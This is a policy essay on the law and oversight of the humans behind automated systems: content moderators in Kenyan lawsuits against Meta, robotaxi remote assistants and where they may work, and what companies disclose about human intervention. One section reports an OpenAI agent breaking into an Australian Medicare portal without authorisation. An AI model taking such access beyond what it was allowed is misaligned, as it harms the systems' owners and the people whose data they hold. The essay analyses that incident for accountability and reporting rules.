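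Meta appealed against both rulings on jurisdiction and lost in September 2024. It had argued that Kenya's constitution does not apply beyond its borders and that the moderators were not Meta employees, according to NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*. By then, about 185 moderators were seeking $1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Meta wanted to take the question to the Supreme Court, but the labour judge declined to suspend the case in the meantime, according to Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*.

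Kenyan courts therefore had the power to judge Meta, but the process was slow. The court had ordered Meta to pay the moderators' wages during the case. When the money did not arrive, the moderators asked the court to hold the company in contempt. In December 2023 the judge refused, finding that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" broken the order, according to TimesLIVE's *Kenyan judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reported that rulings in both cases were due on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed them without setting a new date.

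In April the labour court ruled for 187 former moderators in their case against Meta and Sama, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026), which summarises an allAfrica report. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November a Kenyan campaign group, The Oversight Lab, was still calling for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing firms.

If Meta refused to pay a final award, the moderators could ask a court in California, its home state, to enforce it. California generally recognises foreign judgments for money, but not foreign fines, so a court there might enforce the moderators' compensation even though it would not enforce a Kenyan regulator's penalty. Meta could oppose enforcement by arguing again that the Kenyan court never had jurisdiction.

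### A killing in Ethiopia and a court in Nairobi

The third Kenyan case concerns people in another country who were harmed by posts. In 2021, during Ethiopia's war in its Tigray region, Facebook users in the country accused Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, of links with a Tigrayan party. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead. His son Abrham Meareg, the former Amnesty International researcher Fisseha Tekle and a Kenyan human rights group sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. They want a fund for victims and enough moderators who know the local languages and society. Facebook had too few such moderators in Myanmar.

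Meta argued that its terms of service sent such disputes to American courts. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that Kenya's High Court rejected this argument in April 2025, holding that it had jurisdiction because Facebook's review centre was operating in Nairobi when the petition was filed. The court has not yet decided whether Meta is liable. On 12 November 2026 it was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence.

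In this case, a court had jurisdiction over harm in a third country because of where the overseers worked. That helped the Ethiopian petitioners, who might have struggled to sue at home. But a company that wants to avoid such cases can move its overseers. Sama stopped the work in March 2023, three months after the petition, so a victim who sued over a later post could not have relied on the Nairobi centre in the same way.

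The government of the country where overseers work may not want to use its powers either. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government, which is keen to attract outsourcing jobs, has in effect taken Meta's side. This is another reason to base jurisdiction on where the harm happens, with the overseer's workplace as an additional ground. Kenya would still have jurisdiction over the moderators' own claims about pay and trauma, because that harm happened in Nairobi.

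### AI agents and the reach of European law

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers makers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Suppose a French employer pays a firm in Bangalore to sift job applications with an AI agent, and staff there approve each rejection. The Indian firm is a deployer under the Act, so the competence rule for overseers will bind it from December 2027.

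The Act's preamble is narrower than the article because it refers to output "intended" for use in the Union. That might protect a firm whose client sent the results to France without telling it. Under either wording, the Act places the duty on the firm and none on the person in Bangalore who clicks "reject".

Collecting a fine from a deployer outside the EU could be difficult. The maximum fine for breaching a deployer's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). Makers of high-risk systems that are based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, but deployers don't have to. If the firm in Bangalore has no property in Europe, a French authority has the same problem as the cyclist in Phoenix. It could collect much more easily from the French employer, which may also count as a deployer.

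### An agent in an Australian Medicare portal

Australia had a different problem in 2026, because for almost three months its government did not know that there was anything to punish. Early on 19 June, an agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline from documents released to parliament:

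| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency notices the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
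| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been told |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI later apologised and said it would set up an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

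Australia can legislate against this kind of act. Its criminal code covers unauthorised access to computers and applies when the results occur in Australia, even if the person responsible is abroad. But the main offences require someone to know that the access is unauthorised. The agent is not a legal person, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI approved the break-in or watched it happen. A prosecutor would have to prove fault on the part of the company itself, such as in its management, which is much harder than proving that a hacker meant to get in.

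In this case, apparently nobody was supervising the agent closely enough to count as its overseer, so a rule aimed at individuals would have applied to nobody. Elish is concerned with a different problem, in which a person takes the blame for the system. If only individuals could be prosecuted, a company might even prefer to have no overseer. Only a duty on the company to supervise its agents and report what they do would have applied.

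Australia also had no permit to suspend, because OpenAI didn't need its permission to run an agent that could reach Australian websites. California, by contrast, can take a robotaxi company off the freeway within days. The Australian government's strongest pressure was political. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese raised the delay with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The breach has since strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

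A reporting deadline would be the most useful part of such a law. A robotaxi company in California has 72 hours to pass on a notice about a traffic violation. OpenAI took at least 29 days to send an email about a breach it had already documented. The deadline should run from the day the company finds the breach. The law should also impose a separate duty to look for breaches, because otherwise a company could avoid the deadline by not checking its logs. It should also name an office that has to receive the report and act on it, since OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

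## Whether overseers must work in the country where they intervene

Arizona could deal far more easily with an assistant who misdirects a car in Phoenix if the law made that assistant work in the United States. A rule of this kind is called a location requirement. It says that overseers must be physically present in a given country while they work. The safety argument for it runs as follows:

1. Distance slows an overseer's help or makes it worse.
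2. Foreign staff know the local rules less well.
3. Data and access to the machines are less secure abroad.
4. Misconduct abroad is harder to punish.
5. No lighter measure would solve these problems.
6. So overseers should have to work in the country where they intervene.

The argument fails without the fifth premise, which is easy to overlook. If an exam or a faster connection would solve the problem, a ban on foreign staff is hard to justify on safety grounds.

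Some supporters also want the jobs to be in the United States. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) sponsored a California bill on driverless cars that began with a broad location requirement. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), the union argues that these cars replace human drivers in the United States, so the new jobs, including remote assistance, should be there too. That may be a good reason for the rule, but it has nothing to do with safety. Few jobs are at stake at present. Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, which is about 150 people if the company has about 300 assistants in all.

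### What an extra tenth of a second does

Latency is the delay between an event at the machine and its appearance to the overseer, or between the overseer's input and its arrival at the machine. The table shows one-way latencies in milliseconds, as companies reported them to Senator Edward J. Markey, whose office published them.

| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | Not given |
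| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Motional | 300 from car to assistant, 80 back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Waymo had argued that the quality of the network matters more than physical distance. Markey's office replied that the company's own figures undermine this, since the delay from abroad is two-thirds longer. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 61 milliseconds to travel from Phoenix to Manila and about 14 to reach Novi, Michigan. Both have a point, since distance accounts for roughly half of the extra 100 milliseconds, and indirect cable routes and equipment along the way presumably account for the rest.

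At 25 miles an hour, a car travels 1.1 metres in 100 milliseconds, but many of the cars that send a request for help are stopped or about to stop. The assistant also takes a few seconds to look at the scene and decide, and in three seconds a car that keeps moving at 25 miles an hour covers more than 33 metres. Sending the picture to Manila and the answer back adds only 2.2 metres compared with using an assistant in Michigan.

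Latency matters much more to a remote driver, who has to wait for the picture before reacting and then for the command to reach the wheels. With Waymo's overseas figures, that round trip would take half a second, and a truck at 65 miles an hour would travel 14.5 metres in that time. With its US figures, the truck would travel 8.7 metres. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous level for remote assistance.

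The office also asked whether a slow connection might have given the assistant in the Austin school bus case an outdated picture. The investigators have not said, but that assistant was in Michigan, so requiring assistants to work in the country would have made no difference.

A national border is a poor measure of distance. Under a US location requirement, someone in Honolulu could help a car in Miami, nearly 5,000 miles away, but someone in Windsor, Ontario, about 30 miles from Waymo's centre in Novi, could not. May Mobility has no overseas assistants, yet its worst-case latency was 500 milliseconds, twice Waymo's typical figure from abroad. A legal limit on latency would address the problem directly. It should apply to the slowest 1% of connections, for example, because the average can be low even if the picture sometimes freezes.

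Markey's office is more convincing about disruption, since a damaged undersea cable could cut off an overseas centre. If that removed half of Waymo's assistants during an emergency like the San Francisco blackout, cars could wait twice as long for an answer. A company that uses staff abroad should therefore have to prove that it can manage without them. But a company with all its assistants in one American city would be just as exposed to a local power cut.

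### Who knows the local rules

Experience of American roads is a better argument for using domestic staff than American licences are. An American licence shows that its holder has passed a test on American roads, but Michigan's test does not cover Texas law. Someone who grew up in the United States has seen hundreds of yellow school buses and may react to a stop arm without thinking, while someone in Manila may know the buses only from a training course. Waymo teaches its Philippine staff the American rules, but a person can pass a test on a rule and still be slow to notice when it applies.

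Even so, a location requirement is a clumsy way to select for experience. It would bar a Texan who moved to Manila last month but allow someone who arrived in Texas last month and had never driven there. Markey's office concentrates on licences, and requiring an American licence would at least test some knowledge of American roads, wherever the person worked. A test built from real scenes in the cities where the cars drive would be better than either rule, and would also identify the Michigan assistant who doesn't know Texas.

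### Security and punishment abroad

Remote assistants see live video of streets and sometimes of the inside of a car. Markey has warned that foreign law may apply to overseas centres, in which case a foreign government might order a contractor to hand over footage. Moving the staff to the United States would largely remove that risk if the data stayed there too.

Requiring assistants to work in the country would do less to stop a dishonest employee, who can photograph a screen in Michigan as easily as in Manila. The company can reduce both risks by storing nothing at the overseas centre, blurring faces and number plates when the assistant can answer without seeing them, and showing each assistant only the scene that the car is asking about. These measures would not stop a hostile government from shutting the centre down or taking it over.

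Hostile governments are a reason to exclude particular countries. The main federal bill on driverless trucks would bar the Department of Transportation and recipients of federal funds from buying lidar, the laser sensors that many driverless vehicles use, from "countries of concern". But the bill would treat an assistant in Canada like one in any other foreign country.

A state can already use a company's permit to pressure or punish it, wherever its overseers work, but the permit does not give police access to the overseers themselves. Suppose a remote driver hits someone and a colleague says the driver had been drinking. If the driver were in Phoenix, an officer could get a breath test within the hour and seek a warrant for the driver's phone. If the driver were in Manila, Arizona would have to ask the Philippine authorities for help, and the alcohol would have left the driver's body long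 before the request arrived. Arizona inspectors also cannot make unannounced visits to a control room in another country.

Random testing by the company is only a partial substitute, because the company has an interest in the result. The need for independent testing is the best reason for a location requirement. It is strongest for overseers who steer and brake, because a driver's sobriety and attention just before a crash already matter in criminal law. It is weaker for remote assistants whose advice the car can check.

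### Britain's advice on driving from overseas

The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, found in *Remote Driving* (2023) that British law neither expressly required a driver to be inside the vehicle nor completely prevented remote driving. It recommended banning remote driving from outside Great Britain, mainly because of problems with accountability and enforcement, at least until an international agreement deals with them.

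The recommendation covers only drivers. The commission counts people as drivers if they steer, brake, release a brake or accelerate, or if they watch the road ready to step in immediately for safety. A person in Manila whose only control was an emergency stop button would count as a driver if they had to watch the road and be ready to press it immediately. An assistant who gives the car information but leaves the driving decisions to its software would not count as a driver.

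The commission also complained that existing law places most of the accountability on the individual driver, even when the organisation is at fault. This makes an absent driver a particularly serious problem, because the police cannot reach the person the law mainly holds responsible. According to SCL's *Law Commission says that robust regulation needed before technology is on UK*, the commission proposed that licensed organisations should carry more of the responsibility and that victims should receive compensation without having to prove fault. If Britain adopted these proposals, a ban would be less necessary, although the police would still be unable to breathalyse a driver abroad.

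The advice is not law, and it left the decision to ministers. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act the following year, and the Act's operator licences close part of the accountability gap without an international agreement.

### A federal bill for trucks

The BUILD America 250 Act, a US transport bill, would require remote drivers and dispatchers of driverless commercial vehicles, such as trucks, to be in the United States. The same rule would apply to remote assistants who perform certain parts of the driving task (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Remote assistants, as usually defined, perform no part of the driving task, so it is unclear how many of them the rule would cover. It would not cover ordinary robotaxis.

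The bill would go further and require a human operator on board any automated commercial vehicle carrying mainly children or enough hazardous material to need warning signs.

The bill would also require remote drivers and assistants to hold a commercial vehicle licence, according to Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking* (2026). Cannon (2026) reports in *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks is working its way through* that the Department of Transportation would have to limit how many vehicles one assistant or dispatcher could be responsible for, and that manufacturers would need a plan for detecting false commands and other attacks. These lighter measures address skill, workload and security wherever the person works, so the location requirement mainly adds the ability to inspect and punish.

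The House transport committee advanced the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. The full House never debated it or voted on it, and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress begins in January, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026). Congress has instead extended the existing transport programmes to 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). The bill will lapse with this Congress, but the location requirement may return because Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee next year, wants to base a new bill on this one.

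### California bans overseas drivers but not assistants

California requires remote drivers and assistants to hold a driving licence. According to the California State Assembly, the Department of Motor Vehicles told legislators that it regards a foreign licence as valid, so companies may run remote operations from abroad.

From 1 July 2028, California will require remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid for driving in the state, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). The governor signed the bill, written by Senator Dave Cortese, on 30 September 2026. It sets no such requirement for remote assistants.

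An earlier version of California Senate Bill 1246, from May, would have required assistants, remote drivers and the technicians who attend stranded cars to be in the United States and hold a California licence. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, called the licence rule an arbitrary geographic restriction in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Transportation objected that only residents can get a California licence, so the rule would have excluded Americans in every other state, and that the Supreme Court has generally been sceptical of state laws that make residency a condition of employment. The committee added that assistants perform no part of the driving task and so should not need a US licence.

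The legislature narrowed the rule without changing the reasoning in the law's opening findings. The findings still state that anyone "providing remote input" to a car must be in the United States, because of the risk of longer latency. That wording covers assistants, but the binding section mentions only drivers. The findings also list protecting transport workers as one of the law's aims.

The incidents that supporters cited had little to do with foreign staff. The Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* mentions a car stranded near a grass fire by Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to reach and move it. The release also mentions the San Francisco blackout, when a call to Waymo's emergency line was on hold for 53 minutes, a wait too long to be explained by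 the time a signal takes to cross the Pacific.

Other parts of SB 1246 address those failures directly. Companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions they expect, and enough staff to respond immediately. They must also send a technician when a crash or a stalled car blocks the road. Cities can seek up to $5,000 for each failure to send one, and up to $10,000 for a car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. The law sets no fine for using a remote driver abroad, so the DMV would presumably have to enforce that rule through the company's permit.

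The law's wording on licences may also leave a gap. Cortese's office says remote drivers must have a US licence, but the law requires only a licence "valid for operation in California", and the DMV already accepts some foreign licences. A remote driver in Nevada with a Philippine licence might therefore qualify.

For now, the location rule would change nothing at the seven companies that Markey investigated, since Waymo says that none of its assistants abroad drives. But from 2028, whether a company may send a job overseas will depend on whether the job counts as assisting or driving, so companies will have another reason to describe the work as advice. If a court read California's definition of driving literally and found that it included recognising a school bus, workers at Waymo's centres in the Philippines could no longer identify school buses for cars in the state.

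### Waymo's reasons and the lighter measures

Waymo says it needs teams around the world to provide cover day and night as its service expands to more countries. When it is 3 a.m. in Phoenix, it is 6 p.m. in Manila, and a person working in the early evening is likely to be more alert than one halfway through a night shift. If Waymo arranges its shifts this way, its overseas staff may make fewer mistakes during the American night than staff in the US would. This is a safety reason to allow overseas centres, but it doesn't prove that the service needs them, because Aurora covers nights with American staff, as hospitals do.

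A stronger argument against requiring local overseers is that other countries could do the same. If every country did, Waymo would need a separate team in each, and no team could help another during an emergency. If American lawmakers insist that foreign staff are unsafe, other governments may apply the same principle to Americans, since an assistant in Michigan is as foreign to a British regulator as one in Manila.

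Waymo keeps its Event Response Team in the United States, which is a sensible compromise because a police officer at a crash needs someone who understands how American emergency services work and whom investigators can interview the next day. But the arrangement depends on someone recognising that a case is serious, and the question about the school bus looked routine and went to an ordinary assistant. It would be safer to sort questions by the harm a wrong answer could do, so that those about school buses, railway crossings and emergency scenes always went to the most qualified staff, wherever they were based.

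California could allow overseas assistants on a few conditions. The assistants would have to pass a supervised exam, set by the state rather than the company, on the rules that apply where the cars drive. The car would have to discard any answer based on a picture older than a fixed limit. The overseas centre would store no video, and the company would have to show each year that its domestic staff could cope if the centre went offline. These conditions would not be expensive for a company with a few hundred assistants, and together they would address most of the safety arguments for a ban.

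These lighter measures would therefore probably be enough for assistants. But California has not adopted most of them, and until it does, the public has to trust Waymo's own training and security. Lighter measures are less likely to be enough for remote drivers, since no exam or software can replace a police officer at the control room. That makes California's decision to keep drivers in the country and let assistants work abroad defensible, though its legislature gave latency as the reason.

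### Moderators and people who approve an agent's actions

Latency does not matter in content moderation, because a post can wait for hours. Local knowledge matters a great deal, but it depends more on the moderator's language and background than on where they work. The Burmese speakers who worked in Kuala Lumpur reviewing posts for Facebook were far more useful than an English speaker in Yangon would have been.

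A location requirement could put moderators in danger. If a moderator in Myanmar had removed an army officer's post, the army could have retaliated. Governments that want to control what people read also have a motive to demand that moderators work on their territory. Working from abroad protects moderators in such cases and makes their decisions more independent.

When people approve an AI agent's actions from abroad, the main concern is their access to personal data. A bookkeeper who checks an agent's work may see a client's entire tax file. European privacy law already addresses this without requiring overseers to relocate. When a company in the EU gives a contractor outside it remote access to personal data, the law generally treats this as sending the data abroad and requires safeguards, such as a contract that binds the contractor to European standards. These safeguards protect the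 client's file, but they do not ensure that the bookkeeper knows the client's tax law.

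## What the public should be told about overseers

A client may never find out that someone in another country approved an AI agent's work on their tax return. Senator Ed Markey had to ask at a hearing to learn that Waymo has assistants in the Philippines. Rules on overseers' skill and location do little for the people affected if nobody outside the company can see who is doing the work.

A company can disclose that people step in, how often they do, where they work, how they are qualified, and who they are by name. It can tell the people a decision affects, a regulator, or everyone. Each combination has its own costs and benefits, and a sensible allocation might look like this:

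| | People directly affected | Regulators | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **That people step in** | Before they use the service | Yes | Yes |
| **How often** | The public figures | Full figures, by city and type of request | A yearly figure that is hard to misread |
| **Where they work** | The country, if staff there can see their data | Every site | Countries and rough numbers |
| **How they are qualified** | The standard that applied to their case | Courses, tests and results | Standards and error rates |
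| **Names** | Through a court case, or where a licensed professional decided | On request | No |

### Human work sold as automatic

Telling the public that people step in does a company almost no harm, because it gives competitors no useful information and identifies no employee. Passengers have a practical reason to know, because companies differ in what their assistants can observe. Motional's assistants cannot see or hear inside the car, but Waymo's may check whether the cabin is occupied or dirty. Pedestrians and cyclists also have a reason to know, and only a public statement can reach them.

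Public statements about overseers have to be plain. Waymo tells customers in its help pages that it "doesn't operate any of its cars remotely", as Koopman pointed out. That is true by Waymo's definition of operating a car, but a customer who read only that would not learn that about 70 people are on duty to respond to the cars' requests for help. In *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, Miller (2026) wants such help to seem normal, and companies could help by mentioning it where customers will see it.

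The American company Presto Automation hid how much of its work people did. It sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders and advertised that more than 95% of orders needed no human intervention, but that figure counted only help from the restaurant's own staff. In late 2023 Presto disclosed that off-site workers, in places such as the Philippines, helped with more than 70% of orders. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, found that Presto had misled investors by claiming to have eliminated human order-taking. It ordered the company to stop breaking the law but did not fine it, partly because of Presto's poor finances.

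The second company, Nate, ran a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any website. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with fraud, alleging that investors were told of automation rates above 90% when the true rate was effectively zero. According to the prosecutors, hundreds of workers in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand, and Saniger restricted employees' access to the automation rate by calling it a trade secret. Nate ran out of money in 2023, and its investors lost nearly all of their investment.

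The Presto and Nate cases both concern false statements to investors. The law gave much less protection to the person ordering a burger or the shopper whose card details a stranger may have typed in. A company can also avoid the risk of publishing a false automation rate by publishing none. Waymo is in a different position from Presto and Nate because it has never claimed that its cars get no human help. But Presto's 95% shows that a figure for human intervention is useless unless the company says whose interventions it counts.

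### Seven companies and fourteen questions

Senator Markey tried to get such figures for driverless vehicles. On 3 February 2026 he wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, asking each 14 questions and giving them two weeks to reply. Aurora and Waymo met the deadline, four companies answered on 3 March, and Tesla answered on 26 March. Markey's staff followed up on some of the gaps in the answers and published their findings on 31 March. The same day, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate.

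The companies said a good deal about training, shifts and drug tests, and most gave some figures for latency. But Markey had also asked how often the cars call for help, and in what share of those sessions a person's input changes the car's driving plan. All seven refused to say how often people step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The senator accused them of "a stunning lack of transparency", as reported in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Their letters gave these reasons:

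| Company | Reason for giving no figure |
|---|---|
| Waymo | It is a trade secret, and the raw number of requests is "not material" because the car settles most of them before anyone answers |
| May Mobility | Companies have no standard way of counting, so the figures could mislead; they are also confidential |
| Nuro | Details could harm security or privacy, or reveal confidential information |
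| Aurora | The frequency varies, and operational details are proprietary |
| Tesla | It skipped the question and said that some answers would reveal trade secrets |
| Motional | None, though it described the types of request |
| Zoox | None |

Motional's partial answer shows why a breakdown is of little use without a total. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped a car around an unusual stationary obstacle, and now about 6% do. Suppose the company had 100 interactions per 1,000 miles in 2022. If the ten unrelated to obstacles stayed constant, the total would have fallen to about 11. If the 90 obstacle cases stayed constant, it would have risen to 1,500. The percentages fit both scenarios, though Motional's account of its better avoidance software makes the first far more likely.

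The trade secret argument has some force. A rival that saw Waymo's requests broken down by city and type could learn which situations Waymo's software needs help with. One average for the whole fleet, published after a six-month delay, would reveal much less. Waymo already publishes its crash record, the size of its fleet and the number of assistants on duty, all of which interest competitors.

Secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the figures from a regulator, and several of the companies accept this in part. Interiano offered Markey's office a private briefing on Aurora's operations. Waymo objected to putting the data in a letter that might become public without legal protection, and Tesla offered to discuss other ways to address the senator's concerns. A regulator could accommodate these companies by requiring confidential reports.

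Legislators need the figures as well. An early version of California's SB 1246 would have required one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis. In its analysis, the state Senate transport committee found studies recommending anything from one assistant for two vehicles to one for 12, and noted that data on the ratios companies use is hard to obtain. The right ratio depends on how often cars need help and how long each answer takes, but the early version would have required 1,000 assistants or drivers for 3,000 cars regardless. If each of those cars sent one request an hour that took 20 seconds to answer, about 17 assistants working without a pause could handle them all. If each car sent one every five minutes, it would take 200.

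The public has a weaker claim to the number of requests, because the figure is easy to misread. After Markey's findings came out, Amy Witherite, founder of a law firm, complained that companies had not told anyone "how often a human has to step in to prevent a disaster", according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Some requests concern dangers and others concern litter on the back seat, but a headline that a fleet had asked for help 80,000 times in a week would not distinguish between them.

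No company wants to publish first, because readers would have nothing to compare its figure with and the headlines would be about that company alone. A rule requiring all seven to publish on the same day, using the same definition, would remove both that problem and May Mobility's objection.

### What California stopped counting

California has already tried publishing an intervention rate. From the early years of testing, the state required self-driving car companies to report each year how often a car's autonomous mode switched off because of a failure, or because safety required a person to take over. Journalists ranked the companies using these "disengagement reports", which the industry disliked. In 2020 Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, attacked the measure in an essay called *The Disengagement Myth*.

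The critics were largely right. A company could improve its disengagement rate by testing on quiet suburban roads. It could also tell its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. Companies also had some freedom to decide which interventions were necessary for safety. In a footnote to his letters, Markey mentioned an anonymous former Waymo operator who claimed to have intervened about 30 times a day. Waymo reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles for 2020. It could have reported properly if most of the operator's interventions had nothing to do with safety, but outsiders have no way to check.

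The reports also covered only vehicles under a testing permit. Once a company had permission to deploy its cars, it no longer had to report their disengagements, even though the cars were carrying the public.

In April 2026 California abolished disengagement reports. According to the California State Assembly, companies must instead report miles driven, driving system failures and "immobilisations" for both test and deployed vehicles. Test vehicles must also report hard braking on faster roads. These measures are more useful to someone stuck behind a stalled car, because an immobilisation report includes how long the car stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on a railway line.

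Immobilisation figures reveal almost nothing about remote assistants. An immobilisation counts only if the car has stopped in an active traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. The figures therefore exclude a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and drives itself off after an assistant responds. Of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout, only about 4% would meet the definition if the cars that nobody had to retrieve eventually drove off by themselves.

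The school bus incident in Austin would not have counted either if it had happened in California, because the car did not crash, stall or report a failure.

The March version of SB 1246 would have filled part of this gap by requiring monthly public figures on incidents in which remote assistants, remote drivers or technicians at the scene exercised control. Companies other than Tesla could still have reported zero for their remote assistants every month, because they say those assistants never control a car. The law the governor signed has no such requirement. According to GovBuddy, the Department of Motor Vehicles must publish quarterly statistics for each company from July 2028, including immobilisations, crashes and how fast technicians reach the scene.

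Markey's own bill from January has the same limitation. It would make companies report miles, unplanned stoppages and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Mandate AV Companies Report Traffic Safety Data*, 2026). The senator has since promised another bill with "robust reporting requirements" for remote assistance.

### Two invented fleets

Suppose fleet A's cars request help 20 times per 1,000 miles, and one of the answers changes a car's course. Fleet B's cars request help four times over the same distance, and three of the answers change a car's course. The last two rows of the table assume that each fleet drives 4 million miles a week, about as far as Waymo's fleet did in February.

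| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles | 20 | 4 |
| Changes of course per 1,000 miles | 1 | 3 |
| Share of requests that change the course | 5% | 75% |
| Requests per week | 80,000 | 16,000 |
| Changes of course per week | 4,000 | 12,000 |

Assistants change what fleet B's cars do three times as often as they change what fleet A's cars do, but a newspaper with only the first row would report that fleet A needs five times as much help. If 1% of these changes are wrong, assistants make 40 such mistakes a week with fleet A and 120 with fleet B.

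The number of requests is still useful for staffing. If each request takes the same time to answer, fleet A needs about five times as many assistants, and a blackout would probably disrupt it more. This is a good reason to give the figure to regulators. Publishing it as a measure of quality would repeat the problem with disengagement counts, because the easiest way for a company to improve its figure is to make its cars request help less often, even when they need it.

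Of the two figures, the public needs the number of times people change the car's course. It comes much closer to showing how far the service depends on human judgement, and it counts the moments when a careless answer can do harm. The companies' main argument also depends on this figure. Waymo calls the raw count immaterial because the car settles most questions alone. If so, the number of answers that change the car's course should be low, and Waymo should be willing to publish it.

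Even this figure is flawed, because it omits answers that confirm what a car is already doing. In the Austin case, the car had rightly stopped for the school bus. A correct "Yes" would have kept it there and so would not have counted as changing its course, whereas the wrong "No" would have counted. A fleet whose assistants mostly confirm that a car should stay put would therefore seem to depend on them very little. Some of fleet A's other 19 requests might have led to confirmations of this kind.

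A better measure would be the number of decisive answers, meaning those where the opposite answer would have changed what the car did. Companies could estimate this number by replaying a random sample of requests in simulation with the answers reversed. They should publish it with the share of decisive answers that turned out to be wrong, and a regulator should check a sample, since companies have an interest in marking their own assistants' answers generously.

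These figures on human help show how much a fleet's safety depends on people whose training, tiredness and numbers could change within a month. They don't show whether the fleet is safe. A car that never requests help may be very capable, or it may fail to detect dangerous situations it can't handle, and only its record of crashes and traffic violations will show which. Someone deciding whether to ride in a robotaxi should look at that record first.

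### What platforms publish about moderators

The EU already requires something similar for content moderation, although it concentrates on who the overseers are rather than how often they step in. Under Article 42(2) of the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must publish the following every six months:

- the number of people who moderate content for the EU, broken down by official language
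- their qualifications and knowledge of languages, and the training and support they receive
- indicators of how accurate the platform's automated moderation is, again by language.

In the first reports, from autumn 2023, YouTube listed 16,974 moderators, TikTok 6,125 and X 2,294. All of X's moderators worked in English, while 81 also worked in German, 52 in French and two in Italian. Polish, Dutch, Croatian and Latvian had one moderator each, and one person cannot cover a language day and night, however qualified they are.

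X's next report showed that the company had cut its moderators by almost 20% in about six months and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven. In May 2024 the European Commission cited those figures when it demanded an explanation from X. Because the figures were in the report, the Commission didn't need a leak or an executive's testimony at a hearing to get them.

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025), by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues, uses the reports to compare platforms by how many moderators they have in each language relative to how much people post in it. The paper found that some platforms had no moderators for some official languages, and that where there were moderators, their numbers were often badly out of proportion to the volume of posts. Before the act, researchers had to rely on leaks and interviews for this information,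 as they did with Facebook's Burmese reviewers.

The figures are inexact because a moderator who speaks three languages may be counted three times, and someone who spends an hour a week on Latvian posts may count the same as someone who works on them all day. Platforms also described qualifications in general terms, often in little more than a paragraph about language tests and induction courses. The EU has since introduced a common template for data from July 2025 onward, which should make newer reports easier to compare.

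The list of languages is also too short. Article 42(2) requires figures only for official EU languages, which leaves out Arabic, Turkish and Russian, although millions of people in the EU post in them. It also does not require a platform to say which country its moderators work in.

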